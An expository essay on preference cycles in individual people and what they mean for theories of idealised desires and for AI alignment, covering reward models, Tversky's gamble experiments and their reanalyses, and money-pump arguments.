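# Cyclic preferences in individuals and the learning of idealised desires

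## What a preference cycle is and why it matters for idealised desires

A preference cycle is a set of options in which a person prefers each option to the next and the last to the first, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists and decision theorists mostly assume that rational people have no preference cycles, because a person with one cannot rank the options, and no option counts as the best.

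Preference cycles are especially awkward for a family of ethical theories on which what is good for a person depends on what that person would want after a specified improvement in information, reasoning and coherence. These wants are called idealised desires. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue, have suggested that AI systems should learn idealised desires. If a person's preferences are cyclic, it is unclear what such a system would find. Philosophers also disagree about whether the improvement would remove the cycle, and about whether it should.

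### Idealised desires

People often want things that turn out badly for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and of a person who has no wish to taste pineapple but would love it. Subjective accounts of well-being hold that a person's own desires make things good for that person, so cases like these raise the question of which desires count. The most influential answer, the full information account, counts the desires the person would have if they accurately grasped what each option would be like.

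Sobel traces this answer to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. If a person who is fully acquainted with both x and y prefers x for its own sake, then x does more for that person's well-being than y does. Because the test compares options in pairs, cyclic preferences cause a problem for it. If a fully acquainted judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the test would imply that A is better for that judge than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Most people find it hard to make sense of "better for" as a cyclic relation.

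Later versions of the theory differ in what they improve. Richard Brandt, in a 1979 book, asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. Peter Railton's version, from his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", takes the form of advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage, in which an actual person A becomes A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and whose instrumental rationality is "in no way defective". A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want in A's situation. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and would want the actual Lonnie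 to want those. Railton's use of advice matters because A+ has needs of his own. An all-knowing version of a labourer might long to work on difficult theorems, which would do nothing for the labourer.

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, schematically defines values as exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For him, these conditions mainly involve imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing fully what it would be like for the thing to come about. Michael Smith requires more. In *Internal Reasons* (2004), he ties what is desirable for an agent to what she would desire if she were fully rational, and he takes full rationality to concern the structure of her whole set of desires as well as the information behind them. Smith (2024) repeats in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, which looks back on his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, that a desire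 is open to criticism if it is not part of a "maximally coherent and unified set".

These differences affect how well an account can deal with cycles. A person may know three options intimately and still have cyclic preferences among them, and an account that adds only information then has no further way to remove the cycle. Railton's A+ must have faultless instrumental rationality, but philosophers dispute whether a cycle is a fault of that kind. Smith's requirement of coherence seems to rule cycles out, provided that coherence includes transitivity, but it may not determine which coherent set of preferences replaces the cyclic one. Smith now concedes a related point about different people. He had argued that all ideal reasoners would end up with the same desires, but he now thinks the argument fails because two excellent philosophers could each bring their beliefs and desires into balance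 and end up with different desires.

David Enoch's objection, as Sobel reports it, is that someone who thinks desires create value has no good reason to idealise them first. Enoch draws a comparison with a watch, whose battery we change because there is a correct time for it to match. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, we would not have that reason. Sobel replies that the purpose of idealisation is to give the person an accurate understanding of the option. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has the person cleanse their palate between samples and varies the order, but needs no prior view about the right answer.

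I find it useful to push Sobel's example one step further.

 

Suppose a taster with a clean palate still prefers vanilla to lemon, lemon to coffee and coffee to vanilla. The taster already understands all three flavours, so removing the cycle seems to require a reason beyond the one Sobel gives for idealising.

### Idealised desires as a target for AI systems

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. Gabriel doubts that they deserve much authority, since people choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, sometimes wish others ill, and learn to want less when they have little. A system aligned with informed preferences would do what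 its user would want it to do if the user were rational and informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also lists informed preferences among suggested goals and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

One drawback Gabriel notes is that designers have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe to find informed ones, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. This is a practical problem when a person's preferences form a cycle, because somebody has to decide whether the filter should treat the cycle as a mistake. Gabriel does not settle on informed preferences, since a person can be fully informed and instrumentally rational and still have harmful ends. He ends up favouring principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

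In the most ambitious proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky would say his volition is for box B. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists instructions, intentions and preferences as the three prominent answers to what AI should align with, and introduces Yudkowsky's proposal separately as one approach to value alignment.

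"Any given human is inconsistent under reflection", Yudkowsky writes, and he introduces the term "muddle" for self-contradiction in what a person would want. His example is someone who would not want a banana if given one but would complain indignantly if not given one. A preference cycle looks like another case of muddle, since whichever option the person receives, they would rather have another. If it is, the proposal would give cyclic wishes less weight than clear ones. When the muddle and unpredictability grow too great, the young system is supposed to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down safely.

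Others expect reflection to resolve the cycle. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays to swap tickets each time. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought harder about the money she stands to lose, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. That ranking keeps two of her three preferences and reverses the other. But two other rankings do the same: San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York; and Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco. Her worry about losing money gives her a reason to abandon one of the three preferences, but doesn't determine which.

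An AI assistant could face a choice about whether to correct a cycle in the preferences of the person it serves. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on repairing preferences that break the standard axioms of expected utility theory, gives the example of an assistant serving a gambling addict. The assistant notices a cycle that makes the addict lose money predictably at the casino, although the addict otherwise cares about money, and it might correct the cycle before acting on what it has learned. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should not be aligned with preferences at all, because people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences evidence about those values. On this view, a cycle might be a sign that several values conflict, and an AI system would have no need to turn it into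 a ranking for its own sake.

### Preferences, utility functions and cycles

Write x ≻ y for "the person prefers x to y", where the preference is strict, so that the person is not indifferent between the two. Preferences are transitive if, whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z, it is also true that x ≻ z. A utility function u gives every option a number in such a way that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. No utility function can represent a strict cycle, and the proof takes three lines:

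1. A ≻ B requires u(A) > u(B), and B ≻ C requires u(B) > u(C).
2. It follows that u(A) > u(C).
3. C ≻ A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

A preference cycle also has no best option, if "best" means that the person prefers no other available option to it. The person prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, so for each option there is another they prefer. A cycle differs from indifference, where several options tie for best, and from a gap in preferences, where the person has no view about how two options compare.

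With three options and a strict preference in every pair, there are eight possible patterns. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. Someone who chose within each pair by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a cycle in a single round of answers is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Better evidence comes from offering each pair many times and recording the choice probability, which is how often the person chooses one option over the other.

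### What a reward model can represent

Developers of AI systems rarely ask people for a utility function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method in which people give feedback on a system's behaviour, often by saying which of two samples they prefer. Developers use the feedback to train a reward model, then train the system to earn high rewards from it. Kaufmann and colleagues see an advantage in separating these steps, because developers can evaluate the reward model in isolation.

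For language models the samples are usually two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer x a single score r(x). To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Here P(x over y) is the probability that a person chooses x over y. The formula is easier to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of a choice probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice:

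ln [P(x over y) / P(y over x)] = r(x) − r(y)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives about 90%. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability the formula assigns to the choices people made.

Because each answer has one score, the scores are always transitive. If r(x) is above r(y) and r(y) is above r(z), then r(x) is above r(z), whatever the training data. The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitivity. The log-odds for x over z must equal the log-odds for x over y plus the log-odds for y over z, so the log-odds around any loop of answers must add up to zero. Comparisons that contain a cycle break this condition, but training still returns the scores that fit best, and anyone who looks only at those scores will see an ordinary ranking.

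A strength-of-preference function v(x, y) assigns a score to each pair of options instead of requiring a score for each option on its own. It is positive when the person prefers x to y, and swapping the options only changes the sign, so v(x, y) = −v(y, x). An ordinary utility function u gives the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In general, a strength-of-preference function can represent a cycle, because v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) can all be positive at once.

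### Cycles in one person and cycles in a group

Comparison data usually comes from many people, and a group can produce a cycle even if none of its members has one. The standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, needs three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 ranks x first, y second and z third (xyz).
- Voter 2 ranks y first, z second and x third (yzx).
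- Voter 3 ranks z first, x second and y third (zxy).

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. These three two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. This is an aggregate cycle, which appears only when someone pools the voters' choices. An individual cycle is a cycle in one person's preferences.

A cycle also counts as aggregate if it appears only when choices made by one person in different states are pooled. For example, the three voters could be replaced by one person who holds the ranking xyz on Monday, yzx on Tuesday and zxy on Wednesday. Pooling the three days gives the same two-to-one cycle, although the person's preferences were not cyclic on any day. The distinction between aggregate and individual cycles matters for idealised desires because an aggregate cycle among several people raises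 the familiar problem of how to weigh one person against another, while an individual cycle leaves open whether there is a ranking to find even for one person.

### An example with three jobs

Suppose a person is repeatedly offered two of three jobs, A, B and C, and chooses one each time. The numbers are invented, but specific enough to show how different theories and training methods would handle them.

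| Choice | Choice probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 |

In each pair the person chooses one job more often than not, and these three preferences form a cycle. The person nearly always chooses A over B, but chooses C over A only somewhat more than half the time. If the strength-of-preference function v is the log-odds, then v(A, B) = 2.20, v(B, C) = 0.85 and v(C, A) = 0.41. Their sum is about 3.45, but the Bradley–Terry model requires it to be zero. A reward model that matched the first two rows exactly would predict that the person chooses A over C about 95% of the time, but the person does so 40% of the time.

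There are four main views about how an AI system, or a theory of this person's good, should treat such a pattern. The first is that cycles are noise, produced by errors or by shifts between rankings, and that the person has some ranking at every moment. The second is that people do have cycles but ideal desires exclude them, often because a person with a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person worse off than at the start even though they preferred each trade. Some philosophers argue instead that certain cycles survive full information and careful reflection, so a person's idealised desires may also be cyclic. Some machine-learning researchers hold that learning doesn't require a ranking, because a system can learn the pairwise preferences as they are and then look for a Nash policy, a way of answering, possibly random, that no other way of answering beats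 more than half the time.

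## The view that cycles are noise or shifts between rankings

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Someone who usually takes tea may ask for coffee because they were distracted, or because they want coffee that afternoon. Either kind of variation can make a person's answers form a cycle, even if the person has a ranking at every moment. Some psychologists think such variation explains nearly all the cycles that experimenters have reported. Much of their case depends on one experiment from 1969, which researchers have reanalysed several times.

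### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He began with a rule that an employer might sensibly use. The employer cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two candidates' scores are within 3 points, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Suppose X scores 120, Y 122 and Z 124, and that X has the most experience and Z the least. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z, because each pair is only 2 points apart, but picks Z over X, because Z is 4 points ahead.

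Tversky then designed five gambles that might tempt people to use a similar rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. Such a person would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

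Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern, which meant choosing the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and choosing e over a. These eight came once a week for five weeks and chose four times within each of the ten pairs at every session, so each person made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

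One participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time and e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

Since the answers varied, Tversky needed a definition of preference that allowed for variation. He counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on choice probabilities, which he called weak stochastic transitivity:

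if P(x over y) ≥ ½ and P(y over z) ≥ ½, then P(x over z) ≥ ½

Anyone with one fixed ranking who picks the lower-ranked option less than half the time in every pair will meet this condition, because in each pair they choose the higher-ranked option more often. Six of the eight participants made choices that violated it, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

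### The faulty significance test

Tversky compared how well probabilities fitted the choices with and without the condition imposed, and judged the difference against a standard chi-squared distribution. That distribution is wrong for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. When someone's choices break the inequalities, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the inequalities allow, where the theory behind the chi-squared distribution fails. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation among the eight participants.

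Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, looked through the previous 20 years of research and found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper and fewer than 25 of the correction. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still reported Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

However, the corrected test was conservative. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied more accurate methods to the same choices and found that three of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Those three participants' results are hard to explain as occasional slips around one fixed ranking, but they may have had more than one ranking.

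### The adviser who picks the nearest place

Regenwetter and his co-authors tell a story about Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library on 20 occasions out of 30, the library over the coffee shop on 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre on 20 out of 30. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational. She explains that she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place that is nearer:

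- On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre. The library is the next nearest place and the coffee shop is the furthest.
- On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library. The coffee shop comes next and the alumni centre last.
- On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop. The alumni centre comes next and the library last.

As with Condorcet's three voters, rankings that are each consistent together produce a majority cycle, so the adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity. Even a highly statistically significant violation therefore cannot establish that a person has cyclic preferences.

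The general version of this idea is a mixture of rankings. The person holds each possible ranking with some probability and, when offered x and y, chooses by the ranking they hold at that moment. P(x over y) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The person never slips in this model, since every choice matches their ranking at the time.

### The triangle inequality

It might seem that a mixture of rankings could explain any choices whatever, but there is a limit. Take any ranking of A, B and C, and count how many of these statements are true of it: A is above B, B is above C, C is above A. They cannot all be true, because that would be a cycle, so the count is at most two. Now add up the three choice probabilities. Their sum is the average count across the rankings the person holds, weighted by how often the person holds each one. An average of numbers that are never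 above 2 cannot be above 2 either, so:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Researchers call this the triangle inequality and often write it in the equivalent form P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1, since P(z over x) is 1 minus P(x over z). At least one of the three statements must also be true of any ranking, or there would be a cycle in the opposite direction. So the sum is always between 1 and 2, as Rubinstein and Segal (2011) briefly prove in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*. For Jim's adviser, each of the three probabilities is two-thirds, so the sum is exactly 2, the upper limit.

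Jim considers switching to his friend Bob's adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look more sensible than those of Jim's adviser, and they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But Bob's adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2. If he ranks A above B in 90% of his states of mind and B above C in 90% of them, he must do both in at least 80%. He would then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

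People can therefore pass either test while failing the other. The triangle inequality is also stricter. With three options, three-quarters of possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but only two-thirds satisfy the triangle inequality in both directions.

A companion paper by the same three psychologists, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains that with five options or fewer, choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every set of three options always fit some mixture of rankings. For Tversky's five gambles there are 20 inequalities to check, two for each set of three. With more options the complete list of conditions soon becomes unmanageable, rising to 910 for six options and 87,472 for seven.

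### How often people break the inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants had choice proportions that no mixture would produce exactly, but for five of them the discrepancy was small enough to be due to chance. The sixth chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time. These proportions add up to 2.35. Since Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 for their apparent cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that a single significant result might also be due to chance.

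They also tested 107 data sets in which experimenters had pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, but that many tests at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms. These results are weak evidence about individuals, because a population can satisfy the inequality even if some of its members have cyclic preferences. In some of the studies, people could also go back and change earlier answers, so their choices may not have been independent.

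Data on individuals were scarcer. In one earlier study with many repeated choices, none of the five people tested showed significant violations. In another, four of 12 grey jays did. So Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. They used his gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in every set, with distracting gambles in between, and knew that one choice would be played for real.

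With Tversky's gambles, four of the 18 students fell outside the limits, one of them significantly. With the second set of cash gambles, eight fell outside, again one of them significantly. With the other prizes, nobody fell significantly outside the limits. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what chance would produce.

However, both of these results came from the same student, and both were significant at the 1% level. If the two tests are independent, the chance that any of 18 students with a mixture of rankings would produce two such results is below one in 500, so this student looks like a real exception. The results still don't prove that the student had cyclic preferences, because the test also assumes that people always have a strict ranking, with no ties or undecided pairs, and that each choice is independent of the others.

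The experiment also gives a reason to distrust simple counts of cycles. Each student went through every set of gambles 20 times, and each round contained ten groups of three gambles, so each set gave 200 chances for a cycle. The highest count was 55, close to the 50 expected from tossing a coin, yet that student's choices fitted a mixture of rankings comfortably. The student who broke the inequality had fewer cycles, 29 with one set of gambles and 46 with the other.

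All these results would be unimpressive if the test rarely detected violations. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture fits, and simulated 20 choices per pair for each. The test rejected the mixture in 76.6% of cases, and none of the simulated data sets fell within the limits by chance. By contrast, the choices of 14 of the 18 students fell within the limits with Tversky's gambles. The 76.6% is an average over every kind of violation, including extreme ones, and the test would miss mild cycles more often.

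A more basic limitation is that the test can miss cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but he gives an example of someone who passes the test even though their choices form a cycle in every round. In 66 rounds out of 100, the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choice every time. The three choice proportions are each 0.66, so they add up to 1.98, which is below the test's limit of 2.

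Looking at whole rounds would reveal this person. Rubinstein and Segal prove that someone who draws a fresh ranking for every choice will produce a cycle in at most a third of rounds. Jim's adviser would reach that maximum if each of her three choices came on a separate, randomly chosen day. Tversky's round-by-round answers no longer exist, so nobody can check them this way. Birnbaum prefers to estimate error rates from how often people reverse their own answers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used this method in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* and found that very few of the hundreds of people they tested on Tversky's gambles repeated a cycle.

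The most recent reanalysis, by Ranyard and colleagues, is less favourable to the idea that everyone has rankings. It compared the mixture of rankings with a model in which people weigh the difference between two prizes against the difference between the chances of winning. In this model, the log-odds of a choice depend on how far apart the gambles are in the list, so it amounts to a strength-of-preference function and can contain cycles. For the participant who chose *e* over *a* in 85% of trials, the best-fitting version gives an 82% chance of choosing the larger prize when the gambles are neighbours and a 20% chance when they are at opposite ends. This model had much stronger support than any mixture of rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants.

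Ranyard and colleagues also covered four repetitions of the experiment, three of which used unscreened participants. For 19 of those 77 participants, the best-supported model was one that breaks both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. None of the 19 came from the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, whose group may have been unusually consistent. On this evidence, shifting rankings could account for most people's choices in this kind of experiment, but probably not everyone's.

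### The three jobs

The person in the example with three jobs chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. These rates sum to 2.2, so no mixture of rankings fits. If the person ranks A above B in 90% of their states of mind and B above C in 70%, they do both in at least 60%, so they can rank C above A in at most 40%.

These are the person's true probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.16, and by a rough calculation a test at the 5% level would detect the cycle only about a third of the time. An experiment as large as Tversky's could easily miss a cycle like this one.

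One fixed ranking can still reproduce the figures if each pair has its own error rate. An error here means choosing the job that the person really ranks lower. Three rankings agree with two of the person's three majority choices, and each needs these error rates:

| True ranking | Errors between A and B | Errors between B and C | Errors between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10% | 30% | 60% |
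| C, A, B | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| B, C, A | 90% | 30% | 40% |

Every row contains an error rate above 50%. This is unavoidable, because a fixed ranking with all its error rates below 50% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and these choices do not. Someone who truly ranked the jobs A, B, C would have to choose the worst job, C, over the best, A, more than half the time. This could happen if something about the comparison misled them, such as a salary figure that makes C look better than it is whenever the two appear side by side. But that would be a systematic bias, and it would be misleading to call it noise. Without a limit on the error rates, a fixed ranking can fit any choices, so its fit to these choices is no evidence for it.

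Combining slips with shifting rankings doesn't help much either. If the slip rate for each pair is below 50% and doesn't depend on which ranking the person holds, slips pull every choice probability towards 50%. Without slips, the three probabilities would be higher than 90%, 70% and 60%, and their sum even further above 2.

A fit is possible if the slip rates can change with the ranking. The person might rank the options A, B, C half the time and C, A, B the other half, and mistakenly choose B over A 10% of the time under both rankings. They would also need to choose C over A 20% of the time under the first ranking, and B over C 40% of the time under the second. Under both rankings, the person would confuse their best and worst options more often than adjacent ones, but one would expect ordinary mistakes to be more common between adjacent options.

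### Which ranking an AI system should learn

If a person has one ranking and sometimes slips, an AI system that aims at idealised desires has a clear target in that ranking. The slips are mistakes by the person's own standards, so the system can correct for them without a controversial theory of rationality. More attention or better information should be enough to remove them, and the system can treat the cycle as a measurement problem.

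Shifting rankings are harder to deal with. Jim's adviser is an easy case, since she always wants the nearest place and her ranking changes only because she moves. A system that learned where she teaches each day could predict every choice and would not need a single ranking of the three places. The cycle disappears once the options include her location, as in "the alumni centre when I'm teaching next door".

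But sometimes nothing outside the person explains the shift. Someone comparing jobs might know all the facts throughout, yet care most about pay on some days, free time on others and colleagues on others still. More information would not settle which day's ranking to use. Choosing whatever the person prefers on most days would not always help either, because with three rankings like the adviser's it brings the cycle back. A theory of idealised desires needs a further principle, perhaps that rankings held in a calm mood count for more, or that we should find a compromise between the rankings the person holds in different states.

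A system might not even be able to tell which rankings the person shifts between. Suppose a person is offered jobs A, B and C two at a time, and chooses each job half the time in every pair. They might hold the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, or they might hold all six possible rankings equally often. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, although B is never the person's favourite in the first and is their favourite a third of the time in the second. To tell these cases apart, the system would need to know which choices the person made in the same state of mind.

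Choices that look orderly may also have no ranking behind them. Rubinstein and Segal describe someone who compares two gambles by imagining one possible outcome of each and picking the gamble with the better outcome. The person imagines the outcomes afresh for each pair. With three gambles, this person's answers form a cycle at most 8 times in 27, so most of the time an observer would see a ranking. Rubinstein and Segal warn against treating such a ranking as a guide to the person's welfare.

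## The view that fully rational desires contain no cycles

Some participants in the gambling experiments made choices that shifting rankings do not explain well. Many philosophers would say that these choices tell us little about what the participants would want if they were fully rational. On this view, a cycle is a defect in the structure of someone's desires, and idealisation should remove it just as it removes ignorance. Its defenders need to show that a cycle is a defect, and their best-known argument is that cyclic preferences can lead a person to pay for something they already had.

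### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from 1955. A dean can offer a candidate one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The candidate starts with A. The dean hints that a small gift would secure C, and the candidate gives him $20. The candidate then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

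One payment is enough for the general argument. Let A− be an option exactly like A except slightly worse in some way the person cares about, such as leaving them with a little less money. The person has A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

1. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A. The person prefers C, so they accept.
2. The exploiter offers B in exchange for C. The person prefers B, so they accept.
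3. The exploiter offers A− in exchange for B. The person still prefers A− to B, so they accept.

The person ends up with A−, although they could have kept A by refusing the first offer. To get from this story to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, we need five premises:

- The person is willing to trade whenever they prefer what they would get to what they would give up.
- Small costs do not reverse a preference. If the person prefers A to B, some loss is small enough that they also prefer A− to B.
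- The person's preferences do not depend on past trades. They compare A− with B in the same way whether or not they once had A.
- It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, if you knew from the start which offers were coming.
- If someone's preferences would force them into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

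The premise about small costs is hard to reject, because someone who would not give up even a penny to get A instead of B barely prefers A. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, suggests that the cost could also be time, or the embarrassment of changing one's mind yet again. The other premises are more controversial.

### Seeing the trades coming

A person who knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the last one. They know they would swap B for A−, so accepting B at the second offer would leave them with A−. They prefer C to A−, so they should keep C. They therefore accept the first offer, refuse the second and finish with C, having paid nothing.

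Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump. He also thinks that losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump has to work on a person who knows the whole series of offers in advance.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a more persistent exploiter in *Money Pump with Foresight*. In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the person refuses. The person's later choices will lead them to B if they refuse the first offer and to A− if they accept it. They prefer A− to B, so they accept and end up paying after all.

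To decide what to do in this pump, the person has to predict how they would choose after making an irrational choice. The argument assumes that they would choose rationally from then on, but someone who has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another.

Gustafsson therefore prefers a pump in which the chance to pay comes first. The person has A and knows that the following offers are coming:

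| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A− in exchange for A | They have A− and the offers stop | The exploiter makes offer 2 |
| 2. B in exchange for A | They have B and the offers stop | The exploiter makes offer 3 |
| 3. C in exchange for A | They have C | They have A |

At offer 3 the person would take C, which they prefer to A. So at offer 2 they are really choosing between B and C, and they would take B. At offer 1 they are therefore choosing between A− and B, and they take A−. They have paid for A, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

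Here the person only has to trust their own rationality at offers they could reach without a mistake. Suppose they could reach offer 3 that way. Then at offer 2 they would already have known that refusing leads to C, and they prefer B, so refusing would have been a mistake. Someone who makes no mistakes therefore cannot reach offer 3. The same reasoning rules out reaching offer 2, since refusing offer 1 leads to B and the person prefers A−.

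Foresight keeps the person from paying in the standard pump, but in this one they pay because of it. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost them more than a million dollars, provided that adding a small sum such as a penny to the options does not change their preferences.

### Sticking to a plan

The person could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. This would work, but it requires the person to turn down C at the third offer even though they prefer C to A. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how a rational person could do this and rejects them all.

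On one account, the person acts against their preference. Gustafsson objects that a preference between fully described outcomes already reflects everything the person cares about, so by the third offer nothing they care about supports keeping A. On a second account, making the plan changes the person's preferences, so they now prefer A to C. But then they have escaped the pump by giving up the cycle, which is what opponents of cycles wanted. On a third, making the plan leaves the person unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original case did not include, that of binding oneself in advance.

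The person might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. They would then prefer "A, as planned" to "C, after breaking my plan", even though they prefer C to A when no plan is involved. They might also refuse to pay for A− because they hate the thought that they could have kept A. Both responses conflict with the premise that preferences do not depend on past trades.

Gustafsson answers that if people could distinguish between outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks that having made a plan is not a reason to follow it, and that the lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost that it is irrational to care about for its own sake.

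This reply makes it harder to use the money pump in a theory of idealised desires. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory does not do. If someone understands the situation perfectly and still hates being taken advantage of, a subjective account of well-being needs a special reason to ignore that desire.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose someone who simply prefers more money to less receives an endless series of offers, each adding to what they have. If they accept every offer, they must give all the money back and pay a little extra. Accepting each offer seems right, but accepting them all leaves the person worse off than at the start. Gustafsson replies that a person with foresight would see this, so rationality cannot require them to accept every offer. Wherever they stop, though,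 they miss a further gain. He therefore counts it as irrational to pay for what you could have kept, but not to miss a gain.

### Exploiters who never turn up

Most people with cyclic preferences will never meet anyone who tries to exploit them, and an exploiter might not do very well. In the example with three jobs, if the cost is too small to affect the person's choice probabilities and each choice is independent, the standard money pump would take them through the full cycle only about 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9).

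Gustafsson's pump is less certain to work on this person too, because they cannot be sure what they would do later. Suppose they have A and are considering offer 2. They know that if they refuse B, they have a 60% chance of ending up with C and a 40% chance of ending up with A. They prefer B to C, but their preference for A over B is much stronger, so they may well refuse B.

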